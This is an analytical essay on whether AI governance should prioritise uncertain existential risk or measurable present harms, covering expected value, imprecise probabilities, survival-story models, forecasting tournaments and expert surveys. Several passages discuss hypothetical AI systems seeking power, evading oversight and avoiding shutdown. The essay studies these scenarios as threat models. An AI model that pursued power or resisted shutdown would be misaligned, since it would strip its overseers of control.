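# Unresolved Existential Risk and Measurable Present Harm: Setting Priorities in AI Governance

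## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) raises two sets of concerns that compete for governments' attention. The first set concerns harms that are already happening. Fraudsters use deepfakes (synthetic audio or video of real people), private data leaks, and automated systems discriminate. The second set concerns AI systems far more capable than today's, which some researchers fear could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Regulators have limited staff, money and legislative time, so governments have to decide how much to devote to each.

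A standard way for risk managers to set priorities is to weight the impact of each risk by its likelihood and then put in effort in proportion to the expected harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the international standard ISO 31000 for this method. It requires a likelihood for every risk, but for human extinction caused by AI, nobody has a figure that other informed people feel bound to accept. One argument about priorities in AI governance is therefore that an unsettled probability may be reason enough for precaution, but gives little basis for ranking the risk of extinction above or below harms that people suffer now.

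### Terms

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, uses two examples to explain why the definition goes beyond extinction. In one, a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population at subsistence level, and no advanced civilisation ever emerges again. In the other, a totalitarian regime uses new technology to take permanent control of the world. Permanence is hard to establish, and Greaves notes that someone living just after such a takeover could not be certain it would last.

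Many expert surveys use the word "catastrophe" for much smaller events. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks. They counted an event as catastrophic if, for example, it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a scale of harm that humanity has lived through many times.

A *present harm* is harm that AI systems are already causing, whether or not anyone has measured it well. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists social risks including manipulation, false content at scale, leaks of personal data, discrimination, mass surveillance and the displacement of workers. The paper also separates four senses of the word "risk": an unwanted event that may happen, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. Two people can agree that AI poses an existential risk in the first sense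 and still give estimates of its probability that differ by a factor of 100.

A *probability* is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Some probabilities describe chances in the world, such as the share of similar drivers who crash in a year. A *subjective probability* expresses how strongly a person believes something. Expected-value calculations can use either kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. The arithmetic is the same, but other people have different reasons to accept each kind of number.

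*Expected value* is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. For an act A with possible outcomes o:

EV(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × V(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5, since the walker stays dry and carries it whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the probability of rain is 0.3 instead, leaving the umbrella has an expected value of 7, so the walker should leave it.

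The values matter as much as the probabilities. If the chance of rain is again 0.6 but the same three outcomes are scored 4, 2 and 8, their order is unchanged, yet leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected value, 4.4 against 4. The walker has to know how much worse one outcome is than another, and so would a government comparing extinction with discrimination.

The *marginal effect* of an effort is how much one more unit of spending or work reduces a harm or a risk. It can be larger for a modest problem with a cheap, untried remedy than for a very large problem that nobody knows how to address. The careers charity 80,000 Hours centres its advice on this idea. Its *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* compares problems by what one additional person could achieve, using their scale, neglectedness and solvability. A quantitative version multiplies the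 three factors to give the good done per extra person or dollar.

Disputes about AI are often about marginal effect even when they sound like disputes about probability. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars and asked how anyone could work on that productively now. His objection is at least partly a doubt about what effort would achieve, and a person could share that doubt while thinking the eventual danger serious.

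### The four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. The probability of an existential catastrophe from AI is unresolved.
2. An unresolved risk can still justify precaution.
3. Ranking two concerns requires comparing their expected sizes and what further effort would achieve against each.
4. Researchers can measure some present harms.

"Unresolved" in premise 1 means that informed people give widely different estimates and that there is no agreed method or evidence for deciding between them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a similar claim in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology). They argue that forecasters have neither a reference class (a set of similar past events to count) nor a theory to calculate from. Some economists would go further and call this Knightian uncertainty, in which no probability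 is justified.

An unresolved probability is not necessarily low. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading arguments for expecting AI systems to seek power, to the point of disempowering humanity, do not establish that they would. Thorstad adds that doubts about how likely such threats are may make causes such as poverty and global health relatively more attractive. Anyone persuaded by Thorstad's argument should lower their estimate of the risk, but Premise 1 gives no reason to raise or lower it.

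Much of the support for premise 2 comes from irreversibility. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe and build better safeguards afterwards, which leads some researchers to favour preventing unlikely disasters alongside work on current harms. People who reject the published probabilities can accept this premise too. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development but want governments to adopt policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

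The word "can" in premise 2 matters because an unsettled probability is not enough to make a risk worth guarding against. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments do not worry much about alien invasion, and nobody has settled the probability of that either.

Premise 3 requires more than the ISO rule does. Allocating effort in proportion to expected harm ignores how much harm additional spending would prevent. Two harms of equal expected size may deserve very different budgets if a million dollars prevents much of one and almost none of the other.

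The argument also treats existential risk and present harm as separable, which Kasirzadeh disputes. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis holds that smaller AI-driven disruptions can weaken institutions, markets and trust over the years until another shock causes a collapse from which civilisation does not recover. If that is right, reducing a present harm also lowers existential risk, and that benefit is as hard to quantify as the risk itself.

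Premise 4 makes a modest claim that is easy to overstate. Counting the people exposed to a possible harm does not show how many have been harmed. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) lists "300M+ jobs at risk" as the current impact of labour displacement, but people may keep those jobs. Premise 3 requires both a good measurement of a harm and evidence of how far a given programme would reduce it, and the measurement alone does not provide that evidence.

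### The weak conclusion and the strong one

The *weak conclusion* is that no quantitative ranking of existential risk against present harms is available. It rests on premises 1 and 3. A ranking requires the expected size of each concern, which can't be calculated without a probability, and no probability is available for existential risk.

Premise 4 adds nothing to this step, because precise knowledge of one side does not make up for ignorance of the other. Suppose a surveyor knows that one tower is 200 metres tall, but guesses about a second tower range from 20 to 2,000 metres. The surveyor cannot tell which is taller. If the guesses ranged from 300 to 2,000 metres, the second tower would be taller according to every guess. The weak conclusion therefore follows only if the disputed values fall on both sides of the point where the ranking changes.

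Uncertain probabilities are only one obstacle to a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists imprecise probabilities and incommensurable goods among the major challenges to the theory. Incommensurable goods are, roughly, goods that cannot be compared on a single scale. Comparing a wrongful arrest with a small change in the chance of extinction plausibly involves both problems.

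The *strong conclusion* is that present harms should come first. Public arguments for it include El Louadi's and a 2023 *Nature* editorial that the philosopher Huw Price criticises in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). The conclusion does not follow from the four premises, because if no ranking is available, neither is one that puts present harms first. Reaching it requires another premise, and several have been proposed.

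One argument is that the probability of catastrophe is low. El Louadi argues that we should be sceptical about near-term existential catastrophe because AI systems had not shown sustained self-improvement up to November 2025. This replaces premise 1 with an estimate that is only as reliable as a record ending on that date.

Another possible reason to put present harms first is that work on existential risk currently achieves very little. El Louadi rates the tractability of superintelligence misalignment (an AI system far beyond human ability with goals that conflict with ours) as near zero. But in the same table, El Louadi also gives a low tractability rating to the concentration of power in a few firms, which is counted among the observable risks, so work on an observable risk may not do much good either.

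The argument could also rest on a moral premise. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention two that divide researchers: that people alive today have a special claim over people who will live later, and that the worst off in society should be helped first. Finally, a government might adopt a rule of spending where it can check the results, so that voters can hold it to account. Any of these might be defensible, but none follows from the observation that one probability is unresolved and some harms are measurable.

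People who would put extinction first also need an extra premise. A common one, which Greaves describes, is that the possible loss is so large that even a tiny reduction in its probability could have very high expected value. This premise is a claim about value and about how far value should outweigh doubts over probability.

### What "priority" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "priority", which can refer to whether to act at all, how much to spend, or what to do first.

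A government can decide to act on both concerns if the question is only whether to act at all. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price asks, "Why shouldn't we care about both kinds of AI risks", which is a fair reply to anyone who wants to drop one of them entirely. Premise 2 is enough to support that reply without ranking the risks.

A ministry that cares about both existential risk and present harm still has to divide its budget, and the lack of a ranking makes this harder to do well. Officials would like to spend each additional million dollars wherever it does the most good. This need not mean funding only one problem, since the first sums spent on a neglected problem often achieve more than later ones. But it does require the comparison in premise 3, which, under the weak conclusion, officials cannot make in numbers.

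The order in which a regulator acts is separate from how it divides its money. It might issue a rule against deepfake fraud this spring because the draft is ready, while spending most of its money on a testing laboratory that will take five years to build. Work on a distant danger may also need to start early if the safeguards take long to develop.

Severity ratings alone do not determine how much to spend on a risk or when to start work on it. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave two risks the same mean severity, 3.49 out of 5, assuming that current practice continued: AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and competition that pushes developers to release unsafe systems. The two may still warrant different budgets and starting dates.

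### Near-term is not the same as measured

Writers on both sides often describe the choice as one between near-term and long-term problems. Prunkl and Whittlestone found that these labels combine four separate things: how advanced the AI systems are, how soon the effects arrive, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. Premises 1 and 4 concern how certain the effects are and don't directly concern when they arrive. Some near-term effects can be measured and others can't, and the same is true of long-term effects.

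Bias in health care is a near-term harm that researchers have measured. In a 2019 study that Kasirzadeh cites, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than white patients to whom a widely used American algorithm had given the same risk score.

A catastrophe in the next few years would be near-term but unmeasured. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave an average probability of 21.5% for catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between late 2025 and late 2030, if current practice continued. Although the figure has a confidence interval, the researchers describe such values as summaries of expert belief, not real-world frequencies.

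Carbon dioxide from AI's electricity use is a long-term problem with a measurable source. Much of the warming comes later, but engineers can meter the power and calculate the emissions now. Even a remote catastrophe can have a well-founded probability. In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of asteroids. Scientists estimate the frequency of large impacts, which nobody has observed, by extrapolating from thousands of small ones.

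The familiar example of a long-term, unmeasured danger is humanity losing control of AI systems far more advanced than today's, but current systems can also pose such dangers. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from algorithms already in use could have lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality. They think researchers may neglect this question if they take "long-term" to mean "advanced AI".

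El Louadi's table hides these differences because every observable risk in it is also immediate or ongoing, and none of the speculative risks is. Combining how observable a risk is with how soon it occurs makes evidence that some present harms are measurable look like a case for prioritizing near-term problems in general. A government that moved its money for that reason could end up funding work to prevent a pre-2030 catastrophe, whose probability is no better established than that of extinction by 2100.

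## Why the probability of an AI catastrophe is unresolved

Premise 1, that the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI is unresolved, needs more support than disagreement among informed people. Two doctors can disagree about a diagnosis until a blood test settles the matter. Whether anything could settle the disagreement about AI depends on what people don't know and how they arrive at their probability estimates.

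### Kinds of uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they do not. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) notes that people may not know the odds either because nobody can determine them or because none exist.

A brief from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, illustrates a position in between with a six-sided die. An observer has seen three of the sides, one with a star and two blank. The die therefore has between one and four stars, so the probability of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. An imprecise probability keeps that whole range. Someone who has to give a single number might say 1/3, the share of stars among the visible sides, but that answer hides how much of the doubt comes from ignorance. Seeing the other three sides would remove the ignorance and leave only the randomness of the roll.

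The observer would face an ordinary risk if all six sides were visible. If none were, the observer could still list the outcomes (a star or no star) but would have no grounds for any probability, which is Knightian uncertainty. The observer would be worse off not knowing how many sides the die has, or what else might be on them. Grossi calls this *state-space uncertainty*, meaning that the list of possibilities may be incomplete. Grossi also discusses *option uncertainty*, which is not knowing what a particular choice would lead to.

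*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes how decision theorists distinguish small worlds, in which people know every possible state and consequence, from large worlds, in which they do not. The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory to large worlds.

AI involves all of these kinds of uncertainty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about how a catastrophe would unfold and about the values of the main quantities in any model of it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points to the lack of historical data and adds that observing a system in the laboratory is unlikely to give certainty about how it will behave elsewhere. More data about known scenarios could narrow the range of probabilities, but it could not show that researchers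 have identified every scenario.

Some philosophers think that nobody can consistently say "we don't know" without also assigning a probability. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) appeals to arguments in decision theory that a rational person must represent uncertainty with probabilities. In practice, too, a minister who spends nothing on a danger behaves much like someone who thinks it very unlikely, so refusing to give a number may only hide one. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* asks whether people who dismiss AI risk believe that it is negligible or that we should ignore it even though it isn't.

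It is fair to ask people who treat an unknown probability of AI catastrophe as zero what probability they are assuming, but we can't infer the answer from their decisions alone. A minister who refuses to fund work on preventing a catastrophe might believe the chance is 0.001%, or might believe it is 5% and that the money would achieve nothing. Even if everyone who acts must assume some probability, other people may have no reason to accept it.

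### Past frequencies

In their 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor hold probabilities to a demanding standard: a forecaster must be able to justify them to a sceptic. They are concerned about governments using forecasts of extinction to restrict what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models. They do not object to such forecasts as an academic exercise or as a help to private companies. A government that imposes restrictions owes the people affected an explanation, and a probability alone is not an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify a probability: past frequencies, a model, and the forecaster's judgment.

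Insurers estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have had accidents. They have to choose which drivers count as similar, but that choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. The choice of comparison matters more for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock gives the example of Greece leaving the eurozone, which no country had ever done. A forecaster could still treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and count how often each had happened.

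People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes for estimating the probability of extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reject all three because none provides information about the two main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people could control it.

Price objects in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that this standard would also rule out ordinary risk management. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials to rely on. Price argues that risk managers often have to get rough and contested probabilities from experts, because doing nothing is also a choice. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They say that no reference class is ever clearly the correct one, and that AI differs from other cases only in degree.

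However, the difference in degree is large. The shuttle engineers could examine the damage to rubber seals recovered from earlier flights, but there is no earlier superintelligence to examine. Price's example shows that a probability based partly on judgment can deserve attention, but not how much judgment it can contain before other people may reasonably disregard it.

### Models

A good model can make up for missing history, as it does for large asteroid impacts. Scientists use records of small impacts to find how frequency varies with energy, then extend that relationship to larger energies. They use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few physical assumptions to estimate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky for a long period and ruin agriculture worldwide. The risk estimate is the frequency of impacts above that threshold. Scientists can combine past frequencies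 with a model in this way because the system is purely physical.

For AI, the unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it. Some researchers have tried to forecast when AI will reach human level by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, and assuming how much computation the brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far weaker than those behind the asteroid estimate. The forecasts also don't cover whether people would lose control of such a system.

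A further problem, raised in a reader's comment on the essay, is that a forecast of AI catastrophe includes an unstated guess about how much safety work people will do. An estimate of asteroid risk assumes that nobody intervenes, so a government can compare the danger with and without a programme to deflect asteroids. Climate scientists can similarly describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful.

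The most explicit models divide the question into steps. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
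- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity perishes only if all four safeguards fail. The probability of that is a product in which each factor assumes that the earlier safeguards have already failed:

P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no cultural plateau) × P(alignment fails) × P(oversight fails)

Cappelen and colleagues give a reason to doubt each safeguard. Rapid progress and heavy investment count against a technical plateau. A ban would require competing rivals to agree. Alignment is in doubt because powerful systems may compete with humans for resources. Oversight depends on fallible people and switches, and would have to work for thousands of years.

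If each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. With a 90% chance of failure each, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and with a 10% chance it is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. The optimist's and the pessimist's estimates for any one safeguard differ by a factor of nine, but after four multiplications their estimates of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561. (Cappelen and colleagues apply this factor to the chance of survival, but it belongs to the chance of destruction. The two chances of survival, 99.99% and 34%, differ by a factor of about three.)

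Cappelen and colleagues still think the model supports a risk of at least 5%. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus will save humanity. To keep the total risk below 5%, they must also believe that alignment or oversight would succeed more than 75% of the time if neither plateau held. The model helps to locate disagreements, because an optimist who uses it has to specify which safeguard will work. But its inputs are still judgments. Its results also aren't comparable with forecasts of extinction by 2100, because it covers a few thousand years and its definition of "destruction" includes a future in which humans survive but can no longer make meaningful choices.

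Grossi shows how much the estimate depends on how a modeller divides up the possibilities. Someone with no information about a safeguard might give it a 50% chance of success, which leads to a 6.25% probability of destruction. But the best means of overseeing powerful AI may be other AI systems, which would be useless if alignment had failed. Grossi therefore splits oversight into methods that rely on aligned AI and methods that do not, and treats the two as equally likely. This lowers oversight's chance of success after alignment has failed to 25%, and raises the probability of destruction to 9.4%. A further split, for methods that rely on a ban, raises it to 10.4%. A person without information has no obvious way to choose between the original calculation and the revised one, since the original 50% could already take the failure of alignment into account.

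The estimate falls if the list of safeguards is incomplete. Cappelen and colleagues suggest adding an entry for "other survival stories", which Grossi also gives a 50% chance, reducing the estimate from 6.25% to 3.1%. If that entry contained four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, the estimate would be 0.39%. The ends of the range from 0.39% to 10.4% differ by a factor of about 27, without any new information about AI. Grossi concludes that the model probably supports neither a specific number nor a specific range, since nobody can know how many unknown stories there are. Past inventors faced similar uncertainty. Engineers developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first saw no use for the laser in telephony.

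Grossi also questions whether the safeguards are independent. Suppose an accident frightens governments into attempting a ban, and funding for AI research disappears. If somebody builds a powerful system anyway, the tools for overseeing it will be out of date. The attempted ban would then have weakened oversight, and simply multiplying probabilities leaves out such effects.

Other models use different steps and produce different estimates. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a calculation by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that people will be able to build AI systems capable of planning and strategy by 2070, an 80% chance of strong incentives to do so, a 40% chance that safe versions will be much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones, and a 65% chance that some of the unsafe ones will seek power with severe effects. The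 product is about 14%. After further steps, he estimated a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe. Hadshar also lists outside estimates, including 10% from the philosopher Toby Ord and 0.0005% from James Fodor, both for the period to 2120. These differ by a factor of 20,000, although Ord's figure covers more than extinction.

Carlsmith's fourth step shows why evidence has not narrowed such gaps. The usual argument for it is that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will seek it. Thorstad replies that usefulness is not enough. Most people would find more money useful, but very few rob banks, because they care about other things too. The argument requires AI systems that would pursue power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved, roughly, that in a simple model most possible goals favour keeping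 options open and avoiding shutdown. Thorstad answers that we can infer little from a count of possible goals about the goals that training produces. Someone persuaded by Thorstad could enter 1% where Carlsmith entered 65%, and no calculation within Carlsmith's model would show which figure was right.

A modeller can express such doubts by entering a range for each step. Bates did this in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* and reached a best estimate of a 1.6% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warned that averages mislead when the inputs span several orders of magnitude. Someone who gives equal weight to 10% and 0.01% has an average of about 5%, 500 times the lower figure. An expected-value calculation should use the average, but the average depends almost entirely on the pessimistic end of the range, which is as hard to defend as the rest.

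Models can still help people to agree. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a long dispute in California over what to do with offshore oil platforms, which involved oil companies, fishermen, environmental groups and public agencies. After analysts introduced a model that set out the assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 organisations backed the same plan. But scientists can study oil platforms directly, unlike an AI catastrophe. So far, models of AI catastrophe have been more useful for identifying disagreements than for resolving them.

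### Judgment: the forecasting tournament

Without frequencies or a trusted model, forecasters rely on judgment. The most careful attempt to collect such judgments, in Narayanan and Kapoor's view, is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Some of its 169 participants were experts on particular dangers, and others were superforecasters, whom the organisers chose for their excellent records on short-run questions.

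According to Hadshar, participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, in which each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and earned points for getting that right.

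The median forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among 29 AI experts and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters. Extinction here meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that forecasts also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 0.25% or less and a quarter gave 12% or more. Even a government that trusted only the AI experts would face estimates that differ by a factor of 48.

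Some of the disagreement concerned timing. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the probability of extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AI able to replace human labour cheaply) arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose to 1%, from 0.225% for the same people in the tournament, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the two groups' medians fell only from about nine to six, so most of their disagreement was about what such an AI would do. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places and others would fight back. Those who were worried replied that there are many possible means, including engineered diseases, and that an AI might need to succeed only once.

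Both groups nevertheless gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks. The superforecasters did this despite thinking that nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters saw work on AI as underfunded. People can therefore agree on where to spend extra money while disagreeing about probabilities, but the organisers only asked them to compare existential risks with each other.

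Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument did not materially move either side, although the organisers paid people to be persuasive. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since nobody expected to be embarrassed by the outcome of a forecast for 2100. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

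The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked a new panel of experts about a less extreme event, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their answers from May and June 2026 under two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The tournament had asked about the same kind of catastrophe, so the table shows both sets of medians.

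| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts, 2022 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| More than 10% of people die, superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of people die, AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| More than 10% of people die, experts, slow progress, 2026 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
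| More than 10% of people die, experts, rapid progress, 2026 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 2026 experts' median for 2100 thus varies by a factor of five depending on the pace of AI progress. Forecasters can at least observe that pace, and they have been revising their views of it. Within nine months, both groups on the panel raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Evidence of rapid progress would rule out the slow scenario, but people would still need to judge how dangerous the rapid one is.

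Experts and superforecasters are much closer in their estimates for smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050.

### Surveys of researchers and answers from language models

Surveys have drawn far more participants than tournaments, but those participants gave their answers much less thought. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The question set no deadline. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%.

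Wording had a large effect elsewhere in that survey. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* notes that the researchers' median date for AI matching humans at all tasks was 2047, while their median date for AI being able to fully automate human labour was 2116. Those two achievements are hard to tell apart, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that researchers who care about the danger may be more willing to answer questions about it.

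In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 large language models from 33 developers the survey's question on existential risk. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation of the researchers' answers was five times as large as that of the models'.

It would be a mistake to count this as 241 votes for 10%. Combining many estimates improves accuracy when their errors are independent, because some are too high, others are too low, and the errors tend to cancel. If each estimate has an error variance of σ² and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average of N estimates has a variance of:

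σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If the models' errors were independent (ρ = 0), the average of 241 models would have 1/241 the variance of a single model. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, averaging would reduce the variance by at most 10%, however many models were included.

Nobody has measured this correlation for AI risk, but there are good reasons to expect it to be high. The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which may well include the survey question and its published results. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Developers also train models in similar ways to give acceptable answers. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and that the models may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

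Simple repetition does not explain why more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Kauk raises the possibility that capable models draw on some knowledge of their own abilities, but says that the data do not show this. Price is also only a rough measure of capability. Even a model that knew exactly what it could do would have to guess what later systems will do and how people will respond.

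### Why experts disagree

If experts disagree because they don't know the arguments, reading them should reduce the disagreement. Field (2025) tested this with 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("p(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe). The experts rated nine statements about AI, read a short passage and rated the statements again. Some read a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell or another essay about dangerous technology, while a comparison group read a news article that did not mention existential risk.

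Field found two clusters of belief among experts. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that others overstate the danger. People in the other expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Many experts did not know the literature on the danger. 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals will pursue the same means, such as power. Those who knew the term better were somewhat less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23).

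Field suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The experiment gives that explanation little support, because views barely changed after the reading, by amounts too small to distinguish from chance. However, a passage that takes under five minutes to read is a weak test. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Only about 10% of the experts Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, so the size of each cluster among AI experts in general remains unknown.

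Longer discussion has also done little to resolve the disagreement. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned, and asked them to find out why they differed. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither group moved substantially towards the other. Their forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart. The groups looked for questions whose answers would soon be known and might change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best of these questions to narrow the gap by about one percentage point.

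The two groups agreed much more about the longer term. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned a 40% chance, that AI will severely harm humanity within a thousand years through a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. Many of the sceptics, then, think AI could do serious harm, but expect it to take longer or to fall short of an existential catastrophe.

### What a track record can show

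Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is not enough to justify trusting a forecaster's unexplained estimate of extinction risk. Skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. If someone with a superb record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it. Forecasts for 2100 also take too long to check, and nobody would be alive to check a forecast of extinction that came true.

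Their most technical reason concerns rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions, each with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. G also knows it but never reports less than 1%, even for an event with a true chance of one in a million. F is therefore the better forecaster, but it would take a very long record of forecasts to show this.

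Two common rules score a forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If ε is the floor, here 0.01, the calculation runs as follows:

1. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of all events.
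2. On those events, G's expected score is worse by an amount of order ε under the logarithmic rule. Under the Brier rule it is worse by an amount of order ε², because that rule squares an error that was small to begin with.
3. Averaged over all events, the differences are of order ε² and ε³, or about one in ten thousand and one in a million.
4. Luck makes individual scores vary, with a variance of about 0.1. The average of N scores therefore has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N), which must be well below the difference in step 3 before anyone can see that F is better.
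5. N must therefore be of order 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. With ε = 0.01, that is about 10⁸ (a hundred million) and 10¹² (a trillion) forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no one can tell from a forecaster's record whether the forecaster systematically overestimates rare events. Their figures depend heavily on F and G answering different questions, so that luck on one set does not cancel luck on the other. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on the events below the floor, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. Looking only at the low forecasts requires even fewer questions. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the forecasts look too high, because that result had only about a 5% chance if they were right.

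Overestimates are therefore detectable in fields such as insurance, where rare events number in the hundreds. Nobody has 300 resolved forecasts of events that resemble human extinction by AI. The lack of comparable events, which also prevented the use of past frequencies, is the main obstacle to learning whether events that a forecaster gives a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time.

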